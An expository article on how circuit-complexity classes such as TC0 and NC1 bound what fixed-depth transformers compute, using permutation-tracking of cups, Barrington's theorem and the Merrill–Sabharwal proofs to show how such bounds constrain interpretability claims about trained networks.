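# Circuit-complexity bounds such as TC0 as constraints on the mechanisms of trained transformers

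## State tracking, circuits and what a mechanism claim says

Five cups stand in a row, marked A to E. Someone rearranges them n times, announcing each rearrangement, and a listener must then say where every cup stands. A person can do this in n successive steps by remembering the current order and updating it at each announcement. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, instead process all the announcements at once, in a number of successive steps that stays the same however long the list is. Circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the size and depth of the circuits needed to solve them, provides theorems about what such networks can compute. An explanation of how a trained network works must be wrong if it includes a computation that, according to these theorems, no network of that kind can perform.

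The cups are a small example of state tracking. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, informally describe a state-tracking problem as a text that specifies a sequence of updates to the world, where the task is to work out what the world looks like afterward. Examples include following a chess game from a list of moves, running code in one's head, and remembering who holds which coin in a story where people keep trading coins.

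### Shuffles as permutations

A permutation of five objects, such as cups in a row, assigns each object a different one of the five places. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write a permutation as a string of digits that lists where each object goes. The string 42315 swaps the first and fourth cups and leaves the other three in place. The string 12534 leaves the first two cups in place and sends the third to the fifth place, the fourth to the third and the fifth to the fourth.

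The cups start in the order ABCDE. The shuffle 42315 rearranges them to DBCAE, and 12534 then rearranges them to DBAEC. The single permutation 32514, called the composition (or product) of the two, has the same effect. Applying the two shuffles in the opposite order gives EBDAC, so counting how often each shuffle occurred isn't enough to determine where the cups end up.

The 120 permutations of five objects form a group under composition, called S5. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation must be associative, so that (ab)c equals a(bc), the set must contain an identity element that changes nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. A monoid doesn't require inverses, so it can also describe updates that destroy information, such as "turn the light on, whatever it was before".

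The word problem of a group or monoid is to compute the product of a sequence of its elements (a "word") of any length. Merrill and colleagues use it to formalize state tracking in a world with finitely many states. Each possible update is an element, and the product of all the updates gives the final state. Their simplest example is a world with one light switch. The elements are 0 (do nothing) and 1 (flip the switch), and the operation is addition modulo 2. The word problem is then to compute the parity of a string of bits, meaning whether the number of ones is even or odd. Order makes no difference here, so counting the ones is enough.

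Permutations also have a parity. Any permutation can be built from swaps of two objects, and it is even or odd according to whether the number of swaps is even or odd. For example, 42315 takes one swap and is odd, 12534 takes two and is even, and their composition 32514 takes three and is odd. Parities add modulo 2 under composition, so a listener who only counts the odd shuffles knows the parity of the final arrangement. This narrows the 120 possible arrangements to 60, and a listener who guessed uniformly at random among those would be right one time in sixty.

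Because composing permutations is associative, nobody has to work through the list from the left. Two helpers could each reduce half of the announcements to one permutation, and the second would not need to know where the cups stood at the midpoint. Composing the two permutations gives the answer. With more helpers working on smaller pieces, the number of successive rounds grows much more slowly than the number of shuffles.

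### One forward pass of a transformer

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words. In the cup task, each announced permutation can be one token. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of what theorists have proved about these networks, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe the architecture as follows. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of L layers. Each layer takes in n vectors, one per position, and outputs n vectors.

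A layer has two parts:

- **Attention** moves information between positions. For position i the network computes a score for every position j, from the vectors at i and j, and converts the scores into positive weights w(i,1), …, w(i,n) that sum to 1. Each position j also supplies a value vector v(j), and position i receives the weighted average w(i,1)·v(1) + … + w(i,n)·v(n). A layer usually does this several times in parallel, with different learned weights. In models that generate text, position i receives nothing from later positions.
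- The **feed-forward step** works at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces negative numbers by zero, and then multiplies by a second matrix and adds another constant vector.

Both parts add their results to the existing vector. After the last layer, the network computes a prediction from the final vectors. Li and colleagues train their models to make a prediction at every position, so the prediction at position t should be the arrangement of the cups after shuffle t.

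A forward pass is one run of the network through this stack, from the tokens to the predictions. Training sets the matrices and the designers choose the number of layers, L, and neither depends on the input length n. A list of ten thousand shuffles therefore goes through the same L layers as a list of ten, though it has more positions and so needs more arithmetic in each layer. An older design, the recurrent neural network, carries a state from one token to the next, so its chain of successive steps grows with the list. Merrill and colleagues found that a simple recurrent network with one layer could learn to compose permutations, while transformers with a fixed number of layers could not.

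A language model that generates intermediate text and takes it as input before answering makes many forward passes, so results about a single pass do not carry over unchanged.

### Circuits and three classes of problems

The theorems describe computation in terms of Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops. Its inputs are bits, each gate computes a simple function of the bits it receives, and one gate gives the output. For example, the formula "x1, or not x2, or x3" corresponds to a circuit with one NOT gate and one OR gate. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how long the computation takes if every gate operates as soon as its inputs are ready. Depth is therefore the natural quantity to compare with the layers of a transformer.

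A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, require the family to be uniform, meaning that a single computer program with very little memory can print the circuit for any n. Without this condition, the circuits for different lengths could be unrelated, and some families would solve problems that no algorithm can solve.

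Complexity theorists classify problems by how circuit size and depth grow with n. The three classes needed here all allow polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n.

- **AC0** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. The AND of n bits is the plainest example. One gate computes it, at depth one, whether n is five or five million.
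- **TC0** adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The majority of n bits then takes a single gate. Parity takes a little more. A majority gate with some constant inputs added can test whether at least k of its inputs are 1, and with a NOT gate whether at most k are. Four bits have odd parity if exactly one or exactly three of them are 1, and "exactly three" is the AND of "at least three" and "at most three". For n bits the circuit makes this test for every odd number up to n, all at the same time, and joins the results with one OR gate. The number of gates grows in proportion to n, and the depth does not grow.
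- **NC1** limits AND and OR gates to two inputs each but lets the depth grow in proportion to the logarithm of n. A balanced formula such as "(x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4)" has this form: its gates make a tree, and every further level doubles the number of variables. Three levels are enough for 8 variables and ten levels for 1,024.

AC0 is strictly contained in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta trace this to a 1984 paper by Furst, Saxe and Sipser, whose methods show that polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute majority. Such circuits cannot compute parity either. TC0 is contained in NC1 because a logarithmic-depth tree of two-input gates can compute majority. Replacing every majority gate and every wide AND or OR gate with a tree of two-input gates multiplies the constant depth by a factor proportional to log n, which NC1 allows.

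Nobody has proved that the second inclusion is strict. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) assumes that the two classes differ, and describes this as widely believed but a fundamental open problem. A proof doesn't seem close, since theorists lack strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three, according to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026). Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that nobody has ruled out that TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. An Anthropic model's claimed proof of Valiant's conjecture, reported in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, addresses a different question, about arithmetic circuits for computing polynomials. No human mathematician had checked that proof when Anthropic published it.

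Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, and internal numbers whose length in bits is proportional to log n, computes only functions in TC0. Barrington showed in the 1980s that the word problem of S5 is as hard as any problem in NC1, so a TC0 circuit family for it would make the two classes equal. If the classes are not equal, no such transformer can give the exact final arrangement of five cups for lists of every length in one forward pass. The result depends on that condition, and it only rules out exact answers for lists of every length.

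### What a mechanism claim contains

The theorem applies to every transformer of a certain kind. Interpretability researchers usually study one trained network and want to know which algorithm it runs. A candidate mechanism is a hypothesis that specifies both the algorithm and the range of inputs on which the network is supposed to run it.

To be testable, the algorithm has to specify what happens inside the network. Li and colleagues describe four candidate algorithms for the permutation task, with rules for which value each position holds after each layer. In one, the network composes the shuffles from left to right, one per layer. In another, it composes neighbouring blocks of shuffles, and the blocks double in length from layer to layer. These two algorithms give the same answers whenever both have enough layers to finish, so a high score on the task doesn't show which one the network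 uses.

A claim about a mechanism also depends on the range of inputs it covers, which people state less often. Suppose the network has memorised a table of answers. For sequences of two shuffles, the table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, which a network might well store. For four shuffles it has about 207 million, and no finite table covers sequences of every length. Table lookup may therefore be how the network handles two shuffles, but it cannot be how a network handles all lengths.

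Interpretability researchers use "circuit" to mean the part of a trained network that does a particular job. Merrill and Sabharwal note that this is not quite the formal sense, but they suggest that families of threshold circuits would be a good language for describing the mechanisms that researchers extract.

Linear probing is a common experimental method in work on such claims. Researchers record the network's internal vectors on many inputs and train a linear classifier to read a quantity from them, such as the parity of the current arrangement. If the classifier succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, the vectors contain that quantity in an accessible form, though the network may not use it.

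In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, such as two lists that differ only in the first shuffle, and copy some internal vectors from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer moves towards the first's, those vectors play a causal part in producing it.

For each candidate algorithm, researchers can work out in advance what the two methods should show at each layer if the network runs it. Li and colleagues call this expected pattern the algorithm's signature. For example, if the network composed one shuffle per layer, the arrangement after the tenth shuffle should not become readable until about the tenth layer.

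A bound can therefore rule out candidate mechanisms before anyone has examined the network's internals, but only for particular inputs and under particular assumptions. It does not identify the algorithm a trained network runs on the lists it gets right, or the one it uses when a list is too long for exact tracking, so finding those algorithms requires experiments.

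## Why a fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision lies in TC0

To prove the bound, Merrill and Sabharwal take an arbitrary transformer and build, for each input length n, a circuit that gives the same output on every input of that length. The circuits use threshold gates, which perform the "at least k" and "at most k" tests described above. The proof has to show that, as n increases, the circuits' depth stays constant and their number of gates grows at most polynomially.

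The main assumption is log precision, which means that each vector in the network and each intermediate result fits into c·log n bits, where c is a constant and the logarithm has base 2. For an input of n = 1,024 tokens, log n is 10. A vector of c·log n bits can hold the indices of one or a few positions, but not a copy of the whole input. The number of layers is fixed, and so is the number of attention heads, which run in parallel within each layer. Merrill and Sabharwal write d for the number of layers, which is L in the architecture description above.

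The proof requires few assumptions about what a layer computes. One function, φ, turns a token and its position into a vector. Another, s, takes the vectors h(i) and h(j) at two positions and returns the unnormalised attention weight. A third, f, combines the outputs of the heads with the existing vector and includes the feed-forward step. In the basic version of the proof, φ, s and f can be any functions whose inputs and outputs have O(log n) bits.

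### Local operations as lookup tables

A function that reads c·log n bits has 2^(c·log n) = n^c possible inputs. This is a polynomial number, so a circuit of polynomial size can contain the complete table of answers. It needs three levels of gates:

1. NOT gates supply the negation of each input bit.
2. For each possible input there is one AND gate, which outputs 1 on that input and 0 on all others.
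3. For each output bit there is one OR gate. It collects the AND gates of those inputs on which the bit should be 1.

The circuit has depth 3 and at most n^c + c·log n + m gates for m output bits. Merrill and Sabharwal took the idea from *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) and extended it to functions with several output bits.

For example, a circuit that composes two shuffles of five cups takes 14 input bits, since seven bits are enough to number the 120 permutations. It needs at most 2^14 = 16,384 AND gates and seven OR gates. A depth-3 circuit can also multiply two numbers of O(log n) bits, although no AC0 circuit family can multiply two n-bit numbers.

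A lookup table for the whole input would be too large, because a list of n shuffles, at seven bits each, would need 2^(7n) rows. Lookup tables work for the parts of a layer that read a fixed number of vectors, but the attention sum reads a vector from every position, so it needs a different circuit.

### Adding n numbers

AC0 circuits cannot add n numbers, because the last binary digit of a sum of n bits is their parity, which AC0 circuits cannot compute. Threshold gates make this addition possible, and a standard construction for n whole numbers goes as follows.

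We split each of the n numbers into blocks of log n bits, which is ten bits when n = 1,024. Within one block, each number contributes less than n, so the total is less than n² and has at most 2·log n bits. Threshold gates find this total by testing, for every t up to n², whether the total is at least t. A bit worth 2^r has 2^r wires to each gate, so it counts 2^r times in the test.

Each total is at most twice as long as a block, so the totals of the odd-numbered blocks don't overlap and together form one long number. The totals of the even-numbered blocks form another. AND, OR and NOT gates are enough to add these two numbers. A carry arrives at a given digit exactly when both numbers have a 1 at the same lower digit and, at every digit in between, at least one of them has a 1. The circuit can test all these conditions at the same time, so its depth stays constant.

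Transformers work with floating-point numbers, which represent a value as m·2^e with a mantissa m and an exponent e. Merrill and Sabharwal split the available bits equally between the two. The exact sum of two such numbers may not fit the format. For example, 2^r and 1 each need only a very short mantissa, but 2^r + 1 needs one of r + 1 bits. If that is too long for the format, ordinary hardware drops the 1. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore define addition in three steps: scale all the numbers up by the same power of two so that they become whole numbers, add these exactly, and keep only the leading digits of the result. An exponent of O(log n) bits takes only polynomially many values, so the scaled numbers have polynomially many digits and the construction for whole numbers applies.

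They write d⊕ for the depth of the circuit that performs this addition. It is a constant, the same for every n.

### Stacking the layers

The rest of the proof is an induction over the layers. At layer 0, the circuit computes φ for every position with a lookup table of depth 3. For each later layer, suppose that the circuit already has the previous layer's vectors. It then needs five stages:

1. Look up s(h(i), h(j)) for every pair of positions, at depth 3.
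2. For each position i, add the n results to get the normaliser Z(i), at depth d⊕.
3. Look up the product of h(j) and s(h(i), h(j))/Z(i) for every pair, at depth 3.
4. For each i, add the n products, at depth d⊕.
5. Look up f, applied to the outputs of all heads and to h(i), at depth 3.

The value vectors v(j) don't appear because a linear map produces them from h(j), and that map can move into f. All positions and all heads run side by side, so they add gates without adding depth. One layer then takes depth 9 + 2d⊕, and the whole transformer takes

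3 + (9 + 2d⊕)·d.

For a 12-layer model, the circuit depth is 3 + 12·(9 + 2d⊕) = 111 + 24d⊕. This depth does not depend on the input length n, so a longer input changes only the number of gates.

That number is polynomial but enormous. With twelve heads, f reads thirteen vectors, and even for c = 1 and n = 1,000 its table has about 1,000^13 = 10^39 rows at every position. The circuit is too large to build. Its construction shows that the network's function belongs to TC0, but doesn't explain how a particular network works, since the circuit consists mostly of tables. Merrill and Sabharwal left it to later work to find a practical way of converting transformers into threshold circuits.

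Since φ, s and f stand for arbitrary functions, the bound holds for any weights, whether they are random, set by hand or taken from any stage of training. More data or a different training objective may change which function the network computes, but that function will still be in TC0.

Attention isn't essential to the result either. Merrill and colleagues proved the same bound, again for any weights, for S4 and Mamba. These are two common kinds of state-space model, a network that carries a vector from token to token, with each update linear in that vector.

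### One procedure for all lengths

So far the construction is non-uniform, since it shows only that a suitable circuit exists for each n. Non-uniform circuit families can solve even some undecidable problems. One such problem is to decide, given a string of n ones, whether the nth computer program in some fixed numbering ever halts. No algorithm can do this for every n, but the answer for each n is a single bit, which a circuit can output as a constant. The problem therefore belongs even to non-uniform AC0. Non-uniform classes are thus hard to compare with classes defined by algorithms, such as the problems solvable in polynomial time. Non-uniform classes also fit transformers poorly, because a single finite transformer processes inputs of every length.

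Merrill and Sabharwal's main theorem removes the problem by showing that a single program can print the circuit for any n, with the same depth as before, using only O(log n) bits of memory. The program can't store the circuit it is printing, but it has room for counters that record the current layer, position and head. It pads pieces of the circuit with unused gates so that all pieces of the same kind have the same size. This lets it calculate the number of the gate that holds an earlier result whenever it needs it. The program must also evaluate φ, s and f to fill in the lookup tables, so this version of the theorem requires that these functions be computable in memory proportional to the size of their inputs. Ordinary feed-forward steps meet this condition.

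Log-time uniformity is a stricter condition. It requires a program that can answer questions such as "what type of gate is number i?" and "does a wire run from gate i to gate j?" in time proportional to log n, which is about the time it takes to read i and j. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, proved that the bound holds under this condition too. They pad the size of every block of the circuit to a power of two, so the program can find the block containing gate i by dropping the last binary digits of i.

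The stricter bound implies that no log-precision transformer can compute the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones, which is the number of ways to pick ones from the matrix so that each row and each column contains exactly one pick. Allender proved in 1999 that log-time-uniform TC0 does not contain this problem. The result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, such as TC0 and NC1 being different, but there is no such proof for the composition of permutations.

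### The bound as a sentence of logic

Barrington, Immerman and Straubing showed in 1990 that log-time-uniform TC0 contains exactly the properties of strings that first-order logic with majority quantifiers, or FO(M), can express.

The variables of FO(M) stand for positions in the string. The formula a(i) is true if the token at position i is an "a". Other basic formulas compare two positions or read a binary digit of a position's number, and "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) combine formulas. There are three quantifiers. ∃i means that some position satisfies what follows, ∀i means that every position does, and Mi means that at least half of the positions do. Merrill and Sabharwal give this example:

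(Mi. a(i)) ∧ (Mj. b(j)) ∧ ¬∃k,ℓ. (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k)

If the alphabet has only the letters a and b, the two majority conditions together require equal numbers of each. The remaining condition forbids any b before an a. The sentence is therefore true of aaaabbbb but false of aaabbbbb, which has too few a's, and of baaaabbb, where the letters are in the wrong order.

Majority quantifiers can also express "exactly k positions", so a formula can define parity. A string of bits has odd parity if exactly k positions hold a 1, for some number k whose last binary digit is 1. The parity circuit in the previous section works the same way, with one test for each odd number.

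For every log-precision transformer that gives a yes-or-no answer and has the same weights at all input lengths, there is one FO(M) sentence, also the same at all input lengths, that is true of exactly the inputs the transformer accepts. Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture that sentences with quantifiers nested at most two deep can express every such transformer. They also note that integer division is one of the hardest problems FO(M) can express. It follows that a transformer's answer on any input equals one binary digit of the quotient of two integers that first-order formulas define from the input.

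"A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers" suggests FO(M) as a language for programs that researchers extract from trained networks. Each part of an FO(M) sentence is a condition on the input that a person can read, whereas the parts of a transformer map vectors to other vectors. No one has worked out how to translate a trained transformer into such a sentence in practice. But the logic offers another way to check a candidate mechanism. If no FO(M) sentence expresses the function that the mechanism computes on inputs of every length, no log-precision transformer computes it.

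### How attention and precision change the class

The attention sum is the only part of the proof that needs threshold gates. If a network's type of attention or rounding prevents it from counting over all its positions, the bound tightens from TC0 to AC0.

Under unique hard attention, each head at position i copies the value from the position with the highest score, or from the leftmost such position if there is a tie. Hao and colleagues proved that transformers with this kind of attention recognise only languages in AC0. The result holds even if the vectors contain arbitrary real numbers and the layers compute arbitrary functions.

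Infinite precision doesn't help here because each attention head only copies the vector with the highest score. Before the first layer, a vector depends on one token and its position. With one head per layer, the maximum number of tokens it can depend on doubles at each layer, reaching 2^12 = 4,096 after 12 layers, regardless of the input length n. A list of 4,096 tokens and their positions takes O(log n) bits, so lookup tables can handle every local operation. To select the highest score, the circuit compares all pairs of scores and combines the results with AND gates, which doesn't require a sum. Such a transformer can't compute the parity of a bit string.

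If tied positions share the attention weight equally, the transformer can count again. When all positions tie, the average of their bits is the fraction of ones, which determines whether ones are in the majority. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith showed in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) that transformers with this averaging form of hard attention lie in TC0. The proof for log-precision transformers extends their result to any attention function.

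Precision has a similar effect. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that transformers lie in AC0 if their numbers have a constant number of bits and the network rounds after each addition. A running total with a fixed number of bits has only finitely many possible values, and at some point adding another 1 leaves it unchanged. Equal attention to n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* proves that p-bit numbers round this weight to zero once p is smaller than log log n. With O(log n) bits, by contrast, a network can represent an average over all positions accurately enough to count, as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains. Real models use 16 or 32 bits whatever the input length, and how well either assumption fits them is a separate question.

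Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that transformers with softmax attention stay in TC0 even if the number of bits of precision grows as any polynomial in n. Softmax attention, the standard kind, turns scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum. Lookup tables no longer work at this precision, since a table for n bits has 2^n rows. Chiang instead uses the fact that TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide integers of polynomial length, and he approximates exponentials and square roots by the first terms of a series.

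The attention sum is harder because an exponent with polynomially many bits can be exponentially large, so scaling every term up to an integer could produce integers of exponential length. Chiang groups numbers with similar exponents, adds each group exactly, and proves that only the two groups with the largest totals can affect the rounded answer. This proof is less general than Merrill and Sabharwal's in one respect, because it covers the standard operations of a transformer but not arbitrary functions s and f.

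Chiang also has two results about exact arithmetic. Averaging hard attention with rational weights and no rounding stays in TC0 if the network has no layer normalisation (a step that rescales each vector). Softmax attention over the real numbers stays in TC0 if, for some polynomial q, the output on inputs of length n is always at least 2^(−q(n)) away from the dividing line between yes and no. He concedes that such precision is far beyond anything practical. Still, the results suggest that the bound is not merely an effect of rounding.

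According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), the class remains AC0 for constant precision and TC0 for growing precision even when the width of the vectors grows polynomially with n.

| Assumption | Class | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard attention, any precision | AC0, non-uniform | Hao and colleagues |
| Averaging hard attention, O(log n) bits | TC0, non-uniform | *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* |
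| Averaging hard attention, exact rational arithmetic, no layer normalisation | TC0, log-time uniform | Chiang |
| Softmax attention, constant number of bits, rounding after every addition | AC0, non-uniform | Li, Liu and colleagues |
| Any attention function, O(log n) bits | TC0, log-space uniform | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax attention, O(log n) bits | TC0, log-time uniform, equal to FO(M) | *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* |
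| Softmax attention, polynomially many bits | TC0, log-time uniform | Chiang |

Every entry is an upper bound, so the transformers it covers compute nothing outside the class but may not be able to compute everything inside it. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports a conjecture that TC0 contains languages that no transformer of constant width and log precision can recognise, with either softmax or averaging hard attention. However, Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that log-precision transformers capture all of TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially with n, and *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* contains a similar equality for transformers whose input is padded with polynomially many blank tokens. For a model of fixed width, then, a researcher can reject a proposed computation that lies outside TC0, but can't conclude that the model is able to perform a computation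 just because it lies inside TC0.

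## Composing permutations: which groups lie beyond the bound

TC0 circuits can follow four cups through a list of shuffles of any length, but following five cups is as hard as any problem in NC1. Barrington proved the results behind both statements in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (1986). The journal version of the five-cup result is *Bounded-width polynomial-size branching programs recognize exactly those languages in NC^1* (1989).

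### An AND gate made of shuffles

Barrington proved that a machine can compute majority, which means telling whether most of its input bits are 1, even if it reads one bit at a time and its memory holds only one of five symbols. The machine follows a list of instructions whose length is polynomial in the size of the input. It cannot hold a count, so the task seems impossible, and in 1983 Borodin, Dolev, Fich and Paul had conjectured that no list of polynomial length would be enough for a machine with any fixed number of symbols.

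In Barrington's construction, the machine's memory is the arrangement of five cups. Each instruction reads one input bit and applies one permutation to the cups if the bit is 1 and another, often the identity, if it is 0. The list of instructions is the same for all inputs of a given length, and the machine may read the same bit many times. The permutations must be chosen so that the final arrangement gives the value of a formula.

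A 5-cycle is a permutation that moves all five cups around a single loop. The notation σ = (1 2 3 4 5) means that the cup in place 1 goes to place 2, the cup in place 2 goes to place 3, and so on, until the cup in place 5 goes to place 1. A second 5-cycle is τ = (1 3 5 4 2). Their inverses, σ⁻¹ and τ⁻¹, run around the same loops backwards. Now perform σ, τ, σ⁻¹ and τ⁻¹ in that order:

- The cups start as ABCDE.
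- σ rearranges them to EABCD.
- τ rearranges them to ACEDB.
- σ⁻¹ rearranges them to CEDBA.
- τ⁻¹ rearranges them to DCAEB.

Cup A has gone from place 1 to place 3, C from 3 to 2, B from 2 to 5, E from 5 to 4 and D from 4 to 1, so the product στσ⁻¹τ⁻¹ is the 5-cycle (1 3 2 5 4). A product of this form is called a commutator. It equals the identity whenever the two permutations commute, meaning that their order makes no difference.

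Let the bit x1 control σ and σ⁻¹, and let x2 control τ and τ⁻¹, with the identity in place of each permutation whose bit is 0. If x1 is 0, only ττ⁻¹ remains, and if x2 is 0, only σσ⁻¹ remains. Both leave the cups where they were. The cups end up in a different order only if both bits are 1, so these four instructions compute "x1 and x2". Since a 5-cycle moves every cup, it's enough to check whether cup A is back in place 1.

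### From one gate to a whole formula

In larger formulas, one gate's output must serve as the next gate's input. The gate above produces (1 3 2 5 4), but the next gate may need σ. Barrington uses the fact that renumbering the places can turn any 5-cycle into any other. Here the renumbering is γ = (2 3)(4 5), which swaps places 2 and 3 and places 4 and 5. Performing γ, then (1 3 2 5 4), then γ⁻¹ gives σ = (1 2 3 4 5). If the gate is off, γ and γ⁻¹ cancel. The renumbering needs no extra instructions, because γ can merge with the first permutation of the block and γ⁻¹ with the last.

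Negation also requires no extra instructions. If a block produces σ when a condition holds and the identity otherwise, composing its last instruction with σ⁻¹ makes it produce the identity when the condition holds and σ⁻¹ otherwise. AND and NOT then give OR, since "x or y" means "not (not x and not y)".

In the formula "(x1 and x2) and (x3 and x4)", the first bracket needs four instructions to produce σ, and the second needs four to produce τ. The outer AND also needs a block of four for σ⁻¹ and another for τ⁻¹, which makes 16 instructions in all. Every further level of gates multiplies the length by at most four, so a formula of depth d becomes a list of at most 4^d permutations.

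The list grows exponentially with depth, but formulas in NC1 have depth proportional to log n. At depth c·log n, the list has at most 4^(c·log n) = n^(2c) permutations. For a formula with 1,024 variables and ten levels, the limit is 4^10 = 1,048,576, or n². An efficient procedure for composing lists of permutations would therefore also evaluate every formula in NC1 efficiently.

A problem is NC1-complete if it belongs to NC1 and every other problem in NC1 reduces to it by a very simple translation. The word problem of S5 meets both conditions. It belongs to NC1 because a tree of small fixed circuits, each composing two permutations, computes the product in about log n levels. The translation turns a formula and its input bits into a list of permutations, and it is simple because each permutation depends on a single bit. If a TC0 circuit family solved the word problem, putting this translation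 in front of it would give TC0 circuits for everything in NC1. Barrington showed that the equivalence between such lists and NC1 also holds for uniform families.

The same construction works in A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects. Every 5-cycle is a product of four swaps, so it is even, and the renumberings the construction needs can all be chosen to be even. The word problem of A5 is therefore also NC1-complete.

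### Where the trick breaks down

Permutations of three cups also don't always commute, but their commutators cannot be nested in this way. Let r be the rotation (1 2 3), which moves each cup one place to the right and the last cup to the front, and let x be the swap of the first two places. The commutator of r and x is r², a rotation by two places, so one AND gate works. But rotations of three cups commute, so the commutator of two rotations is always the identity, and the outputs of two AND gates cannot feed a third.

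Three cups still allow a lopsided arrangement that adds one variable at a time. The output of one gate is a rotation, and a new variable can control a swap, so their commutator adds that variable to the AND. Each step doubles the list and adds two instructions. For 20 variables the list has 1,572,862 instructions, whereas a balanced tree of gates in S5 has five levels and needs at most 4^5 = 1,024. Barrington proved that exponential growth is unavoidable with three cups. If the product of their permutations is to take one value when all n bits are 1 and another value otherwise, the length of the list must grow at least in proportion to 2^n.

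Solvability separates the two cases. A group's commutator subgroup is the smallest subgroup that contains all the commutators aba⁻¹b⁻¹ of its elements. A group is solvable if taking the commutator subgroup repeatedly eventually leaves only the identity. For three cups, the six permutations of S3 reduce to the three rotations (counting the identity) and then to the identity alone, so S3 is solvable. The 120 permutations of S5 reduce to the 60 of A5, but A5 is its own commutator subgroup, so S5 is not solvable.

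Barrington's proof of his theorem requires a group that is non-solvable, not merely non-commutative. *Barrington's Theorem* (2008), a post on a computational complexity blog, confused the two conditions, and a reader corrected it in the comments. Barrington agreed there and added a short proof. He explained that the proof needs two permutations that turn into each other, and into their own commutator, by renumbering. Only a non-solvable group contains such a pair. His thesis shows that a version of the argument works in every non-solvable group, though the commutators may have to be combined in products, which makes the list longer by a constant factor at each level.

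### Three cups in constant depth

Solvable groups have a constant-depth method, which is easiest to see in S3. Every permutation of three cups consists of b swaps of the first two places (x) followed by c rotations (r), where b is 0 or 1 and c is 0, 1 or 2. For instance, swapping the first and third places is the same as x followed by r, so b = 1 and c = 1.

To find the product of a list, we move all the rotations to the front and all the swaps to the end. A swap followed by a rotation to the right has the same effect as a rotation to the left followed by the swap, so each rotation changes sign whenever it moves past a swap. The rotations in the i-th shuffle move past all the swaps in shuffles 1 through i. They count as +c if the number of those swaps is even and as −c if it is odd.

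Here is the calculation for five shuffles of the cups ABC:

| Shuffle | b | c | Swaps so far | Signed rotations | Cups afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap first and third | 1 | 1 | odd | −1 | CBA |
| Rotate right | 0 | 1 | odd | −1 | ACB |
| Swap second and third | 1 | 2 | even | +2 | ABC |
| Rotate right | 0 | 1 | even | +1 | CAB |
| Swap first and second | 1 | 0 | odd | 0 | ACB |

The signed rotations add up to 1 and the total number of swaps is odd, so the whole list is equivalent to one rotation, which gives CAB, followed by one swap, which gives ACB. That matches the last column, but calculating the first five columns never uses an arrangement of the cups.

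A threshold circuit can do this in five stages:

1. Look up b and c for every shuffle.
2. For every i, compute the parity of b over the first i shuffles.
3. Look up the signed number of rotations for every shuffle, writing −1 as 2 and −2 as 1.
4. Add these numbers modulo 3.
5. Look up the permutation that the total and the last parity determine.

The second stage needs a separate parity circuit for each i, but these circuits all run in parallel. The fourth stage works like the parity circuit, except that it tests which remainder (0, 1 or 2) the sum leaves when divided by 3. However long the list is, there are five stages, each of constant depth.

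Barrington's proof for an arbitrary solvable group G repeats this idea. Such a group contains a smaller solvable group N and an element a for which every element of G is a power of a times an element of N. Write the i-th element of the list as a^(k(i))·m(i), with m(i) in N, and let b(i) be a raised to the sum k(1) + … + k(i). The product of the whole list is then

(b(1)·m(1)·b(1)⁻¹) · (b(2)·m(2)·b(2)⁻¹) · … · (b(n)·m(n)·b(n)⁻¹) · b(n).

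Modular counting gives every b(i) at once, and every bracket is an element of N. This leaves a word problem in the smaller group N, and the circuit solves it the same way. The number of rounds depends on the group, not on the length of the list. In S3, a is the swap and N contains the rotations. S4, the group of all permutations of four cups, takes four rounds of counting, modulo 2, 3, 2 and 2, so tracking four cups is also in TC0.

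This method uses only AC0 operations and modular counting. Barrington conjectured that circuits limited to these operations cannot compute majority, which would mean that solvable groups cannot provide a substitute for his AND trick.

### The rule for all finite-state tasks

The same distinction applies to updates that cannot be undone. A regular language is a set of strings recognised by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads each string once from left to right. Each string maps every state of the language's smallest automaton to some state, and these maps form a monoid under composition. If every group inside this monoid is solvable, the language is in TC0. Otherwise it is NC1-complete, and therefore outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ.

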